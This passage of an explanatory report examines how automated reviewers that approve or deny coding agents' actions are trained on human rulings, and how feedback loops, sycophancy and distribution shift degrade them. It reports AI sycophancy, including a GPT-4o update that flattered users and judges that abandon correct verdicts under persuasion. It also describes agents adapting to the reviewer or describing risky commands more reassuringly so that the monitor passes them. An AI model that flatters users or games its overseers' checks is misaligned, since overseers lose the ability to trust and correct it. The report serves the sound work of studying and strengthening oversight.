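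An automated reviewer that has read a long script, and whose adjudicators have read a one-line description, is in much the same position as the reporter. But the Alignment Research Center was looking for a training strategy that works in the worst case. In its research, a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" needs only one conceivable situation in which it fails. According to the report, it is not obvious which reporter would result from training. The argument therefore shows that good agreement with rulings does not guarantee an honest reviewer, but it does not show how often training goes wrong in practice.

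Fixing the problem in the worst case has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but the main families of ideas have known counterexamples. One family would reward a reporter for giving different answers in situations that look identical on camera. A human simulator can pass this test by varying its answers at random.

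Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about label errors, and some of their remedies suit reviewers well. One is to penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so a doubtful ruling has no effect on training. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, even if this often leaves the person too unsure to rule. A third is to find the few training examples that most influence the model's behaviour on confusing cases and relabel them carefully or drop them.

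### Evidence from assistants

Most research on sycophancy concerns assistants that answer users' questions, and much of it asks whether preference training is to blame. In this training, people usually compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early findings. Perez and colleagues (2022) showed that dialogue models echo users' stated views. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found sycophancy in several production assistants, and found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

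The clearest case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

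OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. An organisation that trains a reviewer on rulings and then measures the reviewer's agreement with rulings would make a similar mistake, because the same preferences would shape both the training and the test.

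The comparison is imperfect because a thumbs-up rates a whole answer, often for its tone, while a ruling decides whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

Yang and colleagues provide good evidence that human approval is not the only cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). Their three benchmarks tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only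 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Other training stages sometimes had a larger effect. In OLMo 3, the tendency to adopt users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a final stage that rewarded answers a program can verify. So a model can become more sycophantic even in a stage where the reward does not depend on anyone's approval.

These results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones. They may also understate the role of preferences, because frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example answers. In all three families, the answers that the preference data favoured activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did. So the preferences did lean towards sycophancy, but the models had mostly acquired it already.

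### Evidence from judges and reward models

Reward models are closer to automated reviewers, because they score other models' work. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a bias in human comparisons enters a reward model and then grows. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. If 60% of the time people choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it, the agreeing answer gets a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

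Training an assistant against that reward then multiplies the odds of agreement. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn the same lower one,

odds of agreement after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. With a gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. An assistant that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would do so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5.

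Whether a reviewer's bias grows in this way depends on how engineers use the rulings. If the reviewer is trained to predict the probability of each ruling, it reproduces the rulings' bias at roughly its original size, like the approval-predictor with its score of 20%. If it is rewarded each time its verdict matches the ruling, its best policy is to always give the majority verdict, so it would approve all requests like `./publish.sh` even though a fifth of adjudicators would have denied them.

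In the general formula, the shift in an assistant's behaviour is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that it agrees with the user before training. This makes the shift negligible when the assistant is already confident whatever the user believes, and *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the assistant is evenly split. If the same holds for reviewers, biased rulings would move a reviewer most on the uncertain cases that it escalates.

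Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest.

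These reward models did favour correction on most questions, so training on preferences can also push towards accuracy. The experiment used existing reward models, so it does not show how much of the tilt came from human labels.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy increases when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers, because that person may reward agreement with their own misconception. In Codex and Claude Code, the user who sets the task usually also rules on the agent's requests. If the conjecture is right, these rulings are a particularly poor source of labels about harm, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

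*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, provides more direct evidence on sycophancy in judges. It tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether text was toxic or a response unsafe, and then challenged their verdicts. Scripted challenges expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to expert authority or cited a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In a further test, another language model adapted its arguments over ten turns. The judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts on average, depending on the model, after changes that carried no new information (repeating the question, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments). They changed 25–71% after scripted challenges and 62–91% after the other model's adaptive arguments.

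Where the correct answer was known, 56–63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive pressure were away from it. These figures may reflect how often the judges were right to begin with, since a judge that starts out right 60% of the time and changes its verdicts at random will also abandon a correct answer in 60% of its changes. But they do show that the pressure did little to help judges find their mistakes. Yes-or-no verdicts tended to become stricter, while ratings on a five-point scale tended to become more lenient, so a reviewer that gives way under pressure won't always move towards approval.

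The study chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of its datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as effective. The study had no human comparison. Most judges in use today also give one verdict and never receive a reply. Codex and Claude Code are partial exceptions, because a user can object to a denial and ask for a retry.

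Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it arrived as a follow-up message than when they had to evaluate both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made the models easier to sway, even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections worked better than formal critiques. An organisation could therefore send each appeal to a fresh copy of the reviewer, with the denial and the objection presented together. Anthropic chose to remove the agent's prose from the classifier's input, which should similarly limit the classifier's deference to the agent.

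None of these studies trained a reviewer on approve-or-deny rulings and then tested it on cases where adjudicators were known to be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations "inevitably inherit" human biases, but only in its review of related work, where it reports no experiment. Engineers could test this fairly simply by training two copies of a reviewer on the same cases, one with rulings from hurried users and one with rulings from engineers who had read every script, and comparing them on new cases that the users tend to get wrong.

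### Which mistakes a reviewer picks up

Defenders of feedback can correctly reply that random human mistakes largely cancel out. Suppose adjudicators rule wrongly 20% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the case. A reviewer trained on enough of their rulings will give harmful actions a harm score of 80% and harmless ones 20%. It still ranks every harmful action above every harmless one, although engineers have to move the threshold or rescale the scores. Mistakes that adjudicators share do not cancel out, because training on more rulings only reinforces them. The testers who approved most of the planted dangerous commands were making shared mistakes.

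Mistakes that look random across a whole company may also be predictable from a transcript. For example, one user might always read scripts before approving them, while another approves anything with "install" in it. If the reviewer sees their messages, it may learn to tell the two apart by how they write and copy each one's approval habits. Removing names from the training data would not be enough to prevent this.

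A stronger reply comes from research on weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and measured how much of the performance gap GPT-4 recovered. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and GPT-4 would have scored 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% would recover half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that encouraged confident predictions.

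A model can therefore do better than its teacher, so a reviewer might do better than its adjudicators. But the method was particularly poor at training reward models, the setting most like learning from approvals. OpenAI also cautioned that future models may imitate human errors more easily than current models imitate the errors of weaker ones. That seems plausible, since language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of mistakes.

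*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations for why the student sometimes outperforms its teacher: the student has more capacity, its training is more heavily regularised, or training stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors. EleutherAI similarly says that the student must not become too good at matching its teacher's labels, and that in at least some of the 2023 experiments its true performance had started to fall by the end of training. Engineers who train on rulings should therefore use a small set of trusted labels to decide when to stop, because agreement with rulings may still be rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

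*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this point precise for a simple class of models, in which a student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the supervisors' largest error is of a kind the student can reproduce.

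An automated reviewer can't reproduce a person's lapse of attention, because the lapse leaves no trace in the reviewer's input. But a language model can easily reproduce a consistent pattern, such as people approving install commands without opening the script. By this account, weak-to-strong training would remove the harmless lapses and keep the dangerous patterns. The mathematics covers only linear learners, so it gives reason for concern but doesn't predict what will happen with fine-tuned language models.

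Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they have in common. Agreement among adjudicators therefore can't rule out a shared error. In Li and Cai's model, a limited number of correct labels can supply the missing information, because the supervisors' labels leave only a few quantities unknown. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most of this research assumes clean data, but in practice the teacher and the data are often systematically biased.

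### When approval is the right target

On questions of consent, which are only part of the problem, a reviewer may be right to predict what the user would say. If the user is happy for the agent to overwrite a branch that only they use, the reviewer has no further standard to apply. Rulings on what a user meant are good evidence about what users mean, provided that the user understood the question.

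But a reviewer can be 97% sure that a user would agree to a force-push if asked, and the user still hasn't agreed to it. If the policy requires permission, the reviewer has to determine whether the user's words gave it. A model trained to predict approvals may learn to skip that step, and Anthropic's classifier already tends to treat earlier statements as permission for actions they did not cover. The training label for permission should be whether the request covered the action, and the later approval or denial should be recorded separately.

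This also complicates the effort to remove sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to users is one way models revise their answers in response to new information, which they need to do. In its experiments, when the user and an apparently reliable source conflicted, models sided with the source more often. It warns that interventions against sycophancy may make models less responsive to context in general. A reviewer that ignored what users say could not tell what they had consented to. It should believe a user who says "you may delete that branch", but give little weight to the same user's assurance that an unread script is safe.

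### Better labels and models of belief

For questions of harm, the most practical solution is to take labels from later outcomes, or from security engineers who have read the script, instead of from quick approvals. These labels give the accurate reviewer the lower loss in the cases where a reviewer that predicts approval previously had it.

For the vault, Christiano and colleagues considered the equivalent fix of installing more cameras and having people watch more closely. They thought it sensible but did not want to rely on it, since a sufficiently sophisticated system might still find plans that fool everyone. This objection seems less pressing for today's coding agents. Many of the bad rulings come from people who did not look at the file, and an engineer who opens it can often see the problem. The objection will matter more as agents' actions become too complex for engineers to check,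 or as agents adapt to the reviewer.

Maia Polo and colleagues correct language-model judges to better match human ratings. They acknowledge that a gap between human and model ratings may be due to human bias, and that their corrections are relative to human preferences and not "in absolute terms". Such corrections are fine for predicting what people will prefer, but they would make an accurate reviewer less accurate whenever the people are mistaken.

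Another approach keeps the ordinary rulings and changes how engineers interpret them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. They cite an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. If engineers know what the evaluators believed, they can correctly infer from the reward that the evaluators value grasping.

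In the theory, a person values an outcome by adding up its features. Let λ be the list of features that an action really has, ε the features that the evaluator believes it has, and *R* the value that the evaluator puts on each feature. Then

true value = λ · *R*

feedback = ε · *R*

Suppose a script has two features, "installs the package", worth +1, and "leaks a password", worth −10, so its true value is −9. An adjudicator who has read only the description believes the script just installs the package, and gives it +1. Ordinary training would attach +1 to the whole script, including the leak. If engineers know what the adjudicator believed, they can conclude from the ruling only that installing the package is worth +1, and nothing about leaks.

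A second ruling can supply the missing value. If an adjudicator recognises a leak elsewhere and gives it −10, engineers can combine the two rulings and work out that the script is worth −9, even though everyone who saw it approved it. But if no adjudicator ever believes they are looking at a leak, no number of rulings will determine how bad leaks are. Lang and Forré prove more generally that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the cases they see cover every combination of features that can occur.

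ε is difficult to obtain. The theory assumes that engineers know the evaluator's beliefs and that the evaluator gives a number, but a ruling is usually just yes or no. Lang and Forré suggest building approximate models of belief from large language models, but they report no experiment. A crude version is already possible because software can log whether the adjudicator opened the script before ruling. If they didn't, engineers could treat the approval as a judgment of the description alone and exclude it from the data used to teach the reviewer about scripts.

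### Whether feedback reintroduces the problem

A general-purpose model that becomes a reviewer is already prone to sycophancy. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that models acquire most of this tendency before preference training, and *Jagged Judges* found that frontier models still give way when they act as judges. It is therefore probably wrong to say, as some critics might, that training on rulings reintroduces a flaw that preference training first produced and developers have since worked to remove. Feedback could make the tendency stronger or weaker, depending on the rulings. If the training set includes many cases in which a confident user was wrong and a careful adjudicator said no, the reviewer should learn to defer less.

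Approval-prediction is different because feedback can introduce a new form of it. Preference training may have taught the model what people like in an answer, but not which dangerous commands a particular company's adjudicators tend to miss. A reviewer that works from a written policy gets no training signal from those adjudicators until someone trains it on their rulings. The GPT-4o update suggests that the amount of feedback matters too, since OpenAI said user ratings did damage partly by weakening a signal that had kept sycophancy down. An organisation that wants to use rulings about harm should therefore keep them a small part of training, alongside cases labelled by people who checked the facts, and should test each new version on requests that its adjudicators are known to get wrong.

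## What happens when the reviewer is retrained again and again

An organisation might get reliable rulings on a well-chosen mix of cases and train a reviewer that is better than its predecessor on last month's actions. The fifth premise is that the new reviewer will also be better next month, and that the same will hold after every later round of training. The main threat to this premise is distribution shift, a change in the kinds or proportions of cases between the training data and later use.

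### Four sources of shift

- **The reviewer.** Retraining changes the reviewer's scores and therefore which cases it escalates. If it learns that uploads to the company's own buckets are safe, it stops escalating them, and the next batch of rulings contains none.
- **The agents.** A new agent model proposes different actions, and an agent whose training rewards approved requests may adapt to the reviewer itself.
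- **The world.** Developers adopt a new hosting service, and agents start sending it files. Nobody has ever ruled on such a case.
- **The standard.** The company decides that agents may no longer push code straight to a shared branch. Last month's approvals of such pushes were right at the time and are wrong now.

The new hosting service leaves old rulings correct but incomplete, while the new standard makes some of them wrong, so training on more old rulings does more damage. Agents can cause either problem as they adapt. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) draw this distinction for loan applicants in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Some applicants improve their finances, and a given financial profile still carries the same risk as before. Others change what the application shows without becoming more likely to repay, so the same profile now carries more risk. An agent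 that learns to propose safer commands is like the first group. If it only learns to describe the same commands more reassuringly, earlier rulings on reassuring descriptions become misleading.

A monthly log of escalations shows only the combined effect of retraining and changes in the actions being reviewed. If escalations fall from 500 to 300, engineers can separate the two causes by running the previous version of the reviewer on the new month's actions. If that version would have escalated 500, retraining caused the fall, and if it would have escalated 300, the actions changed. The test doesn't show whether the 200 missing cases needed a human.

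### How a missed harm becomes permanent

Suppose agents run 100 similar install scripts a month, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer escalates anything with an estimated risk of 5% or more, and at first it escalates all 100. Adjudicators deny 4 of the harmful scripts and approve everything else, so 6 harmful scripts run. The reviewer learns from these rulings to estimate the risk at 4%. That is below its threshold, so next month it passes all 100 scripts, and 10 harmful ones run instead of 6.

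From then on nobody rules on these scripts, so no further ruling can correct the estimate. If the adjudicators had caught one more, the estimate would have been 5% and the scripts would have kept coming to them. (Catching 4 in 10 is already about three times as good as the testers who met a planted dangerous command.)

Better adjudicators reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Suppose they have a 60% chance of catching each harmful script, so that the denial rate averages 6%, which is above the threshold. There is still a 17% chance that they catch four or fewer in any given month. If engineers retrain every month on only that month's rulings, there is an 89% chance of at least one such month in a year, and one is enough to cause the failure. Training on all past rulings lowers that chance, though the first few months remain risky.

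Wrongly blocked actions are easier to fix than wrongly passed ones, because users object to them far more often. Over many rounds of retraining, human rulings will therefore tend to correct excessive strictness and leave excessive leniency in place.

Public records can mislead in the same way. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which studies complaints to New York City, warns that when fewer complaints from an area are escalated, fewer defects are recorded there, which doesn't mean the area is safer. A model trained on these records could learn to escalate even fewer complaints from that area.

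The usual remedy is to give every case some chance of being labeled. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses an AI design in which a fast predictor selects which steps the system executes, then learns only from those steps. The paper proposes giving every candidate step a minimum probability of execution. Randomizing only among the candidates that clear the predictor's threshold would not work, because the rest would still never be executed. For an automated reviewer, the equivalent is to audit a random sample of the actions it passes.

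An audit breaks the loop only if the auditors are more accurate than the original adjudicators. A 5% audit would send a person an average of 5 of the 100 scripts each month. If the auditors, like the adjudicators, catch 40% of harmful scripts, they will find an average of 0.2 a month. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each find twenty times, so the estimate is again 4 harmful scripts in 100, which is too low. Auditors who caught every harmful script would get the correct estimate of 10 in 100 on average, but it would take time, because in about 60% of months the audit would include none of the ten harmful scripts.

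### What a stable point guarantees

Machine-learning researchers call predictions performative when they change the data that the model later meets. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model and *D*(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use. Retraining means choosing the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

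θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on *D*(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that model would produce. A stable model may not be optimal, because although no other model fits the present data better, another might have a lower loss on the data it would produce.

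As Valdrighi and colleagues recount, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point under certain conditions. The proof uses three constants: ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, β limits how strongly the loss's gradient reacts to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If engineers start from two different models, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, at most about 3% of the original distance is left after five rounds. If it is 1 or more, the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

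An automated reviewer doesn't meet these conditions. Its escalation threshold can make the labelled data change abruptly. When the score for the install scripts drops from 5% to 4.9%, all 100 rulings disappear at once, so no fixed ε limits the change. The losses used to fine-tune language models also lack the bowl shape that the proof requires. Even when the data shift in simple ways, *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves that plain retraining can be suboptimal.

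Retraining may still produce a stable model, as it does in the install-script example. The reviewer gives the scripts a 4% risk and passes them, and nothing in its later training data contradicts that estimate. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a stable model as one that "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to", but in this example the model is not optimal. An organisation that sees the same escalation rate and the same agreement with adjudicators for six months has learned only that the loop is steady. The reviewer could still be passing ten harmful scripts a month.

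Most of the theory also assumes that every case gets a label. Valdrighi and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that retraining only on labelled cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if the model has no influence on the cases. In their example, all cases are positive, with nine tenths of one kind and one tenth of another. The model has a single adjustable number. Raising it makes the model more confident that the rare kind is positive and, to the same degree, that the common kind is negative. If every case is labelled, training sets the number to zero, which gives both kinds a 50% chance of being positive. If only the rare kind is labelled, training pushes the number to its maximum, and the model confidently classifies the rare tenth correctly and the other nine tenths incorrectly.

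Their remedy is to keep the unlabelled cases in training. For each one, engineers state a range that contains the true probability, and the model trains against roughly the worst case in that range. The result provably stays within a certain distance of the solution that full labelling would give, and this distance shrinks as more cases are labelled or the ranges get narrower. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. For actions that a reviewer passes, engineers can't justify a range narrower than 0% to 100% until somebody audits some of them, so this method also depends on an audit.

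### A more hopeful result

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can recover the truth even if the model strongly influences its own labels. This matters for reviewers because adjudicators often defer to the reviewer's verdict. Suppose that the share of actions they deny depends 10% on the true risk and 90% on the reviewer's current score. The true risk is 10% and the reviewer starts at 2%. Each round of retraining then gives

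next score = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × current score

The score rises to 2.8%, then 3.5%, and reaches 7.7% after twelve rounds. It eventually approaches 10% because the true risk moves it in the same direction every round, while the reviewer's own contribution only repeats the existing score.

If the model's influence is stronger still, plain retraining can diverge. Hardt shows that a penalty on large scores, or rescaling after each round, restores convergence. These fixes preserve the ranking of cases, but the scores themselves may be wrong, so an organisation that sets a threshold at 5% would have to recalibrate the scores before using them.

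The proof also requires every kind of case to remain in the data, and escalation by score doesn't ensure that. With a 5% threshold, the reviewer that starts at 2% would never get a ruling and would stay at 2%. Retraining also recovers whatever signal stays constant in the *rulings*. If adjudicators who ignored the reviewer would still catch only 4 harmful scripts in 10, retraining would converge on a risk of 4% instead of 10%.

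### Six monthly retrainings at Pinterest

Pinterest has tested repeated retraining on real data with this kind of gap in the labels. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for one type of low-quality content. Lightweight models settle the easy items. A compact model that reads images and text scores the rest, passes those below a threshold and escalates the others to people. People review escalated items by default, while passed items get labels mainly through audit sampling. The system records whether each label came from an escalation or an audit, and how likely the item was to be audited, so that engineers can weight the audited items when estimating the miss rate.

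In production, the system passed 42.0% of these harder items automatically, compared with 20.5% for the module it replaced, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7%. These gains came from introducing a better model, so they are not evidence about retraining.

The retraining experiment was offline and used six consecutive months of production data. Each month, software selected 50,000 examples from the stored cases and trained the previous version further on them. Gao and colleagues then tested the result on the following month, which the model had not yet met. They compared three approaches:

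- no retraining
- representative replay, which trains on a random sample that preserves the natural mixture of cases
- constrained replay, which adds recent items and items the model was unsure about, but accepts a batch only if its share of low-quality items and its spread of scores stay close to those in real traffic

If a batch failed these checks, the software replaced some of the specially chosen items with representative ones. The table gives the average miss rate when the system passes the lowest-scored 30%, 40% or 50% of items.

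| Approach | 30% passed | 40% passed | 50% passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 13.0% | 17.1% | 21.7% |
| Representative replay | 8.6% | 13.0% | 17.7% |
| Constrained replay | 6.0% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

If half the items were passed, the system would miss 217 of every 1,000 low-quality items without retraining, 177 with representative replay and 133 with constrained replay. Representative replay, which uses a random sample of stored cases, therefore accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

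The training mixture made a large difference in a stress test on the final month. With half the items passed, representative replay missed 15.6% of low-quality items, training on uncertain items missed 16.0%, and a hybrid strategy missed 21.4%. Training that concentrated on the model's own errors missed 71.9%. Random scoring would miss 50%, so this model had learned to give low-quality items *lower* scores than the rest.

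Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on distorted labels. A plausible mechanism is that most known errors are false alarms, because people see every escalated item but only a sample of the passed ones. A model trained mainly on false alarms repeatedly learns that items which look bad are fine. Engineers who train a reviewer on its overturned denials would run much the same risk.

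Labelled feedback clearly helped here when its mix was controlled, which is evidence for the fifth premise. But the retrained versions never ran in production, so they never decided which items people would label. The experiment therefore tests whether retraining keeps up with changing content, but not whether a retrained model that controls escalation would stop escalating the items whose labels it needs.

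### Rulings that settle nothing

A controlled mixture can still contain guesses. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, handles them in its customer-service system. A screening model searches the service agent's conversations for possible mistakes. The conversations it selects go through a detailed analysis and an independent review. The review confirms a mistake, finds that the behaviour was expected, is inconclusive, or fails.

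In CARE, confirmed mistakes become positive examples for the screener, and conversations with expected behaviour become negative ones. Inconclusive and failed cases are left out of both sets, so a broken check never counts as evidence that a conversation was fine. The system also selects some conversations near the screener's threshold and some with low scores or of rare kinds, because selecting only the highest scores would reinforce the screener's past bias. An external AI model makes most of these judgments, and people review some of the cases it can't confirm, so CARE is better evidence about how to handle verdicts than about how good human verdicts are.

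The same rule could prevent the install-script loop. Suppose adjudicators caught 4 of the 10 harmful scripts because they opened 40 of the 100 scripts and approved the other 60 unread. Counting the unread scripts as safe gives a risk of 4 in 100. Leaving them out gives 4 in 40, which is the true 10%, so the reviewer keeps escalating. This works only if the unread scripts are harmful about as often as the ones adjudicators read. If adjudicators skip scripts that look routine, the estimate will probably be too high, but later rulings can at least correct that error.

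Jiang and colleagues also show how a small batch of corrections can ruin a model. Keeta retrained its service agent, not the screener, five times on the agent's confirmed mistakes. The rate of such mistakes in offline tests fell from 6.4% to 2.0%, though it rose slightly in the second round. The last round used only 280 corrected decisions. Ordinary fine-tuning on them made the model call tools continuously. Preference training made it hand conversations to a human in the first turn, so it completed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 95.2% before the update. Keeta instead adopted a method that trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself that sees the diagnosis and the correction. The model trained this way completed 94.1%.

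The model that handed everything over had a mistake rate of 1.9% because it hardly did anything itself. A reviewer that escalated every action would likewise have a miss rate of zero from its own decisions, so engineers comparing versions also need to check the escalation rate.

### When the standard changes

Keeta's service policies change often, which could make old examples wrong. CARE evaluates each mistake against the policy in force when it happened and keeps that policy's text in the training input, so an old example still correctly shows what to do under the old policy. The aim is a model that follows whichever policy it is given. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is "argued rather than measured", because they tested each version only on the latest policy.

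An automated reviewer could use the same method if its input includes the written policy. Last month's approval of a push to the shared branch would stay in the data, paired with the policy in force at the time. Without the policy text, an identical push rejected under a newer policy would carry the opposite label, and the reviewer could only learn the average of the two.

Another option is to relabel the old cases. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a screening system that flags or clears alerts in a credit business. Partway through, the rule changes, and the existing system now flags too much. Software then proposes changes to the system's rules, and a gate tests each one on past cases before admitting it.

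When the gate used the old labels, it rejected every proposal because correct adaptations looked like mistakes. When the simulation relabeled the old cases by applying the new rule to their stored facts, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals. None of those 144 increased errors on past cases held back from the gate. False alarms fell to the level of the correct rule after all the mild and moderate changes, but after the most severe structural change, the gate blocked the correct replacement in half of the runs.

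Akhtyamov also tried accepting any proposal that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. People reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so nearly all the visible errors were false alarms. The system reduced them by flagging fewer cases. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. For one kind of change, it missed an average of 79.7% of those cases, while the false-alarm rate looked as good as under the correct rule.

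The simulation used random search instead of a language model, so it shows what such a gate can select, not what a real system would propose. Software can also relabel old cases only under a rule that a program can apply to stored facts, such as "No pushes to the shared branch". But if the company changes how explicit a user's permission must be, people will have to rule on many of the old cases again.

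### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, if these systems continue to learn after release, their developers must prevent biased outputs from shaping later inputs, or make this as unlikely as they can, and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. The install-script loop seems to fit this description, since the reviewer's decision to pass the scripts determines what its next training set leaves out. The article doesn't prescribe a method, such as a random audit or a limit on how often to retrain.

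The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and its start date was previously 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So it could matter a good deal whether a round of retraining counts as a significant change.

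These rules would probably cover an automated reviewer that screens job applications, but usually not one that approves a coding agent's shell commands, even if its developers retrain it every month on the cases it escalates.

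## Turning rulings into written rules or precedents

An organisation can act on a ruling without retraining the reviewer. It can amend the reviewer's written policy, store the ruling as a precedent for the reviewer to consult, or change the agent's permissions so that the same request never needs review. Suppose a coding agent asks to write files to `../build-cache`, a folder next to its project. The reviewer denies the request, and the user, who owns the folder, overrules the denial. That ruling could become a sentence in the policy, a stored example, or an entry in the list of folders the agent may write to. A person can read and dispute any of these changes, and deleting one later is much easier than removing a single lesson from a model's weights.

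### One override, one retry

Codex limits an override to one retry of one action, so a ruling doesn't apply beyond that retry unless someone chooses to extend it. The user runs `/approve` and selects one of up to ten recent denials, and Codex marks the approval in the reviewer's input. According to OpenAI, the reviewer may still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

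For the build folder, the user's override should be enough, because the only question was whether the user minded. If the agent tried to upload customers' passwords, the policy might forbid it whatever the user said, and the reviewer would be right to deny it again. A training example labelled "approve" would not record that the override covered only one action or that the user's authority has limits.

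The drawback is that if the agent needs the folder in thirty separate sessions, the user may have to overrule the reviewer thirty times. People who keep answering the same prompt tend to stop reading it.

### Changing the permissions

The user could follow OpenAI's advice to fix the sandbox boundary first, by adding `../build-cache` to the folders that Codex may write to. The equivalent for commands is a prefix rule, which covers every command that starts with certain words. OpenAI recommends precise prefixes such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and warns against broad ones such as `python`, which can run almost anything.

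Rules saved from approvals can easily be too broad. When a user adds a command to the allow list in Codex's terminal interface, Codex saves a rule so that future runs can skip the prompt. Codex may also propose a command prefix to allow during an escalation, and OpenAI tells users to review it carefully before accepting. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

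Auto-review never checks actions that the permissions already allow, so an overly broad rule removes both the automated and the human check. Even a reviewer that has become too lenient through bad training still examines each request. Changing the permissions is therefore the best option when the rule is narrow, but probably the worst when it is broad.

Engineers can measure how broad a rule is before they adopt it. Suppose last month's logs contain 400 commands that start with `python`, and 12 of them ran the reporting script that a user approved. A rule for `python` would also exempt the other 388, while a rule for `python scripts/report.py` would exempt only the 12. Even the narrow rule specifies only the script's name, so an agent that can edit the script can change what the rule allows.

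### Amending the policy after a disagreement

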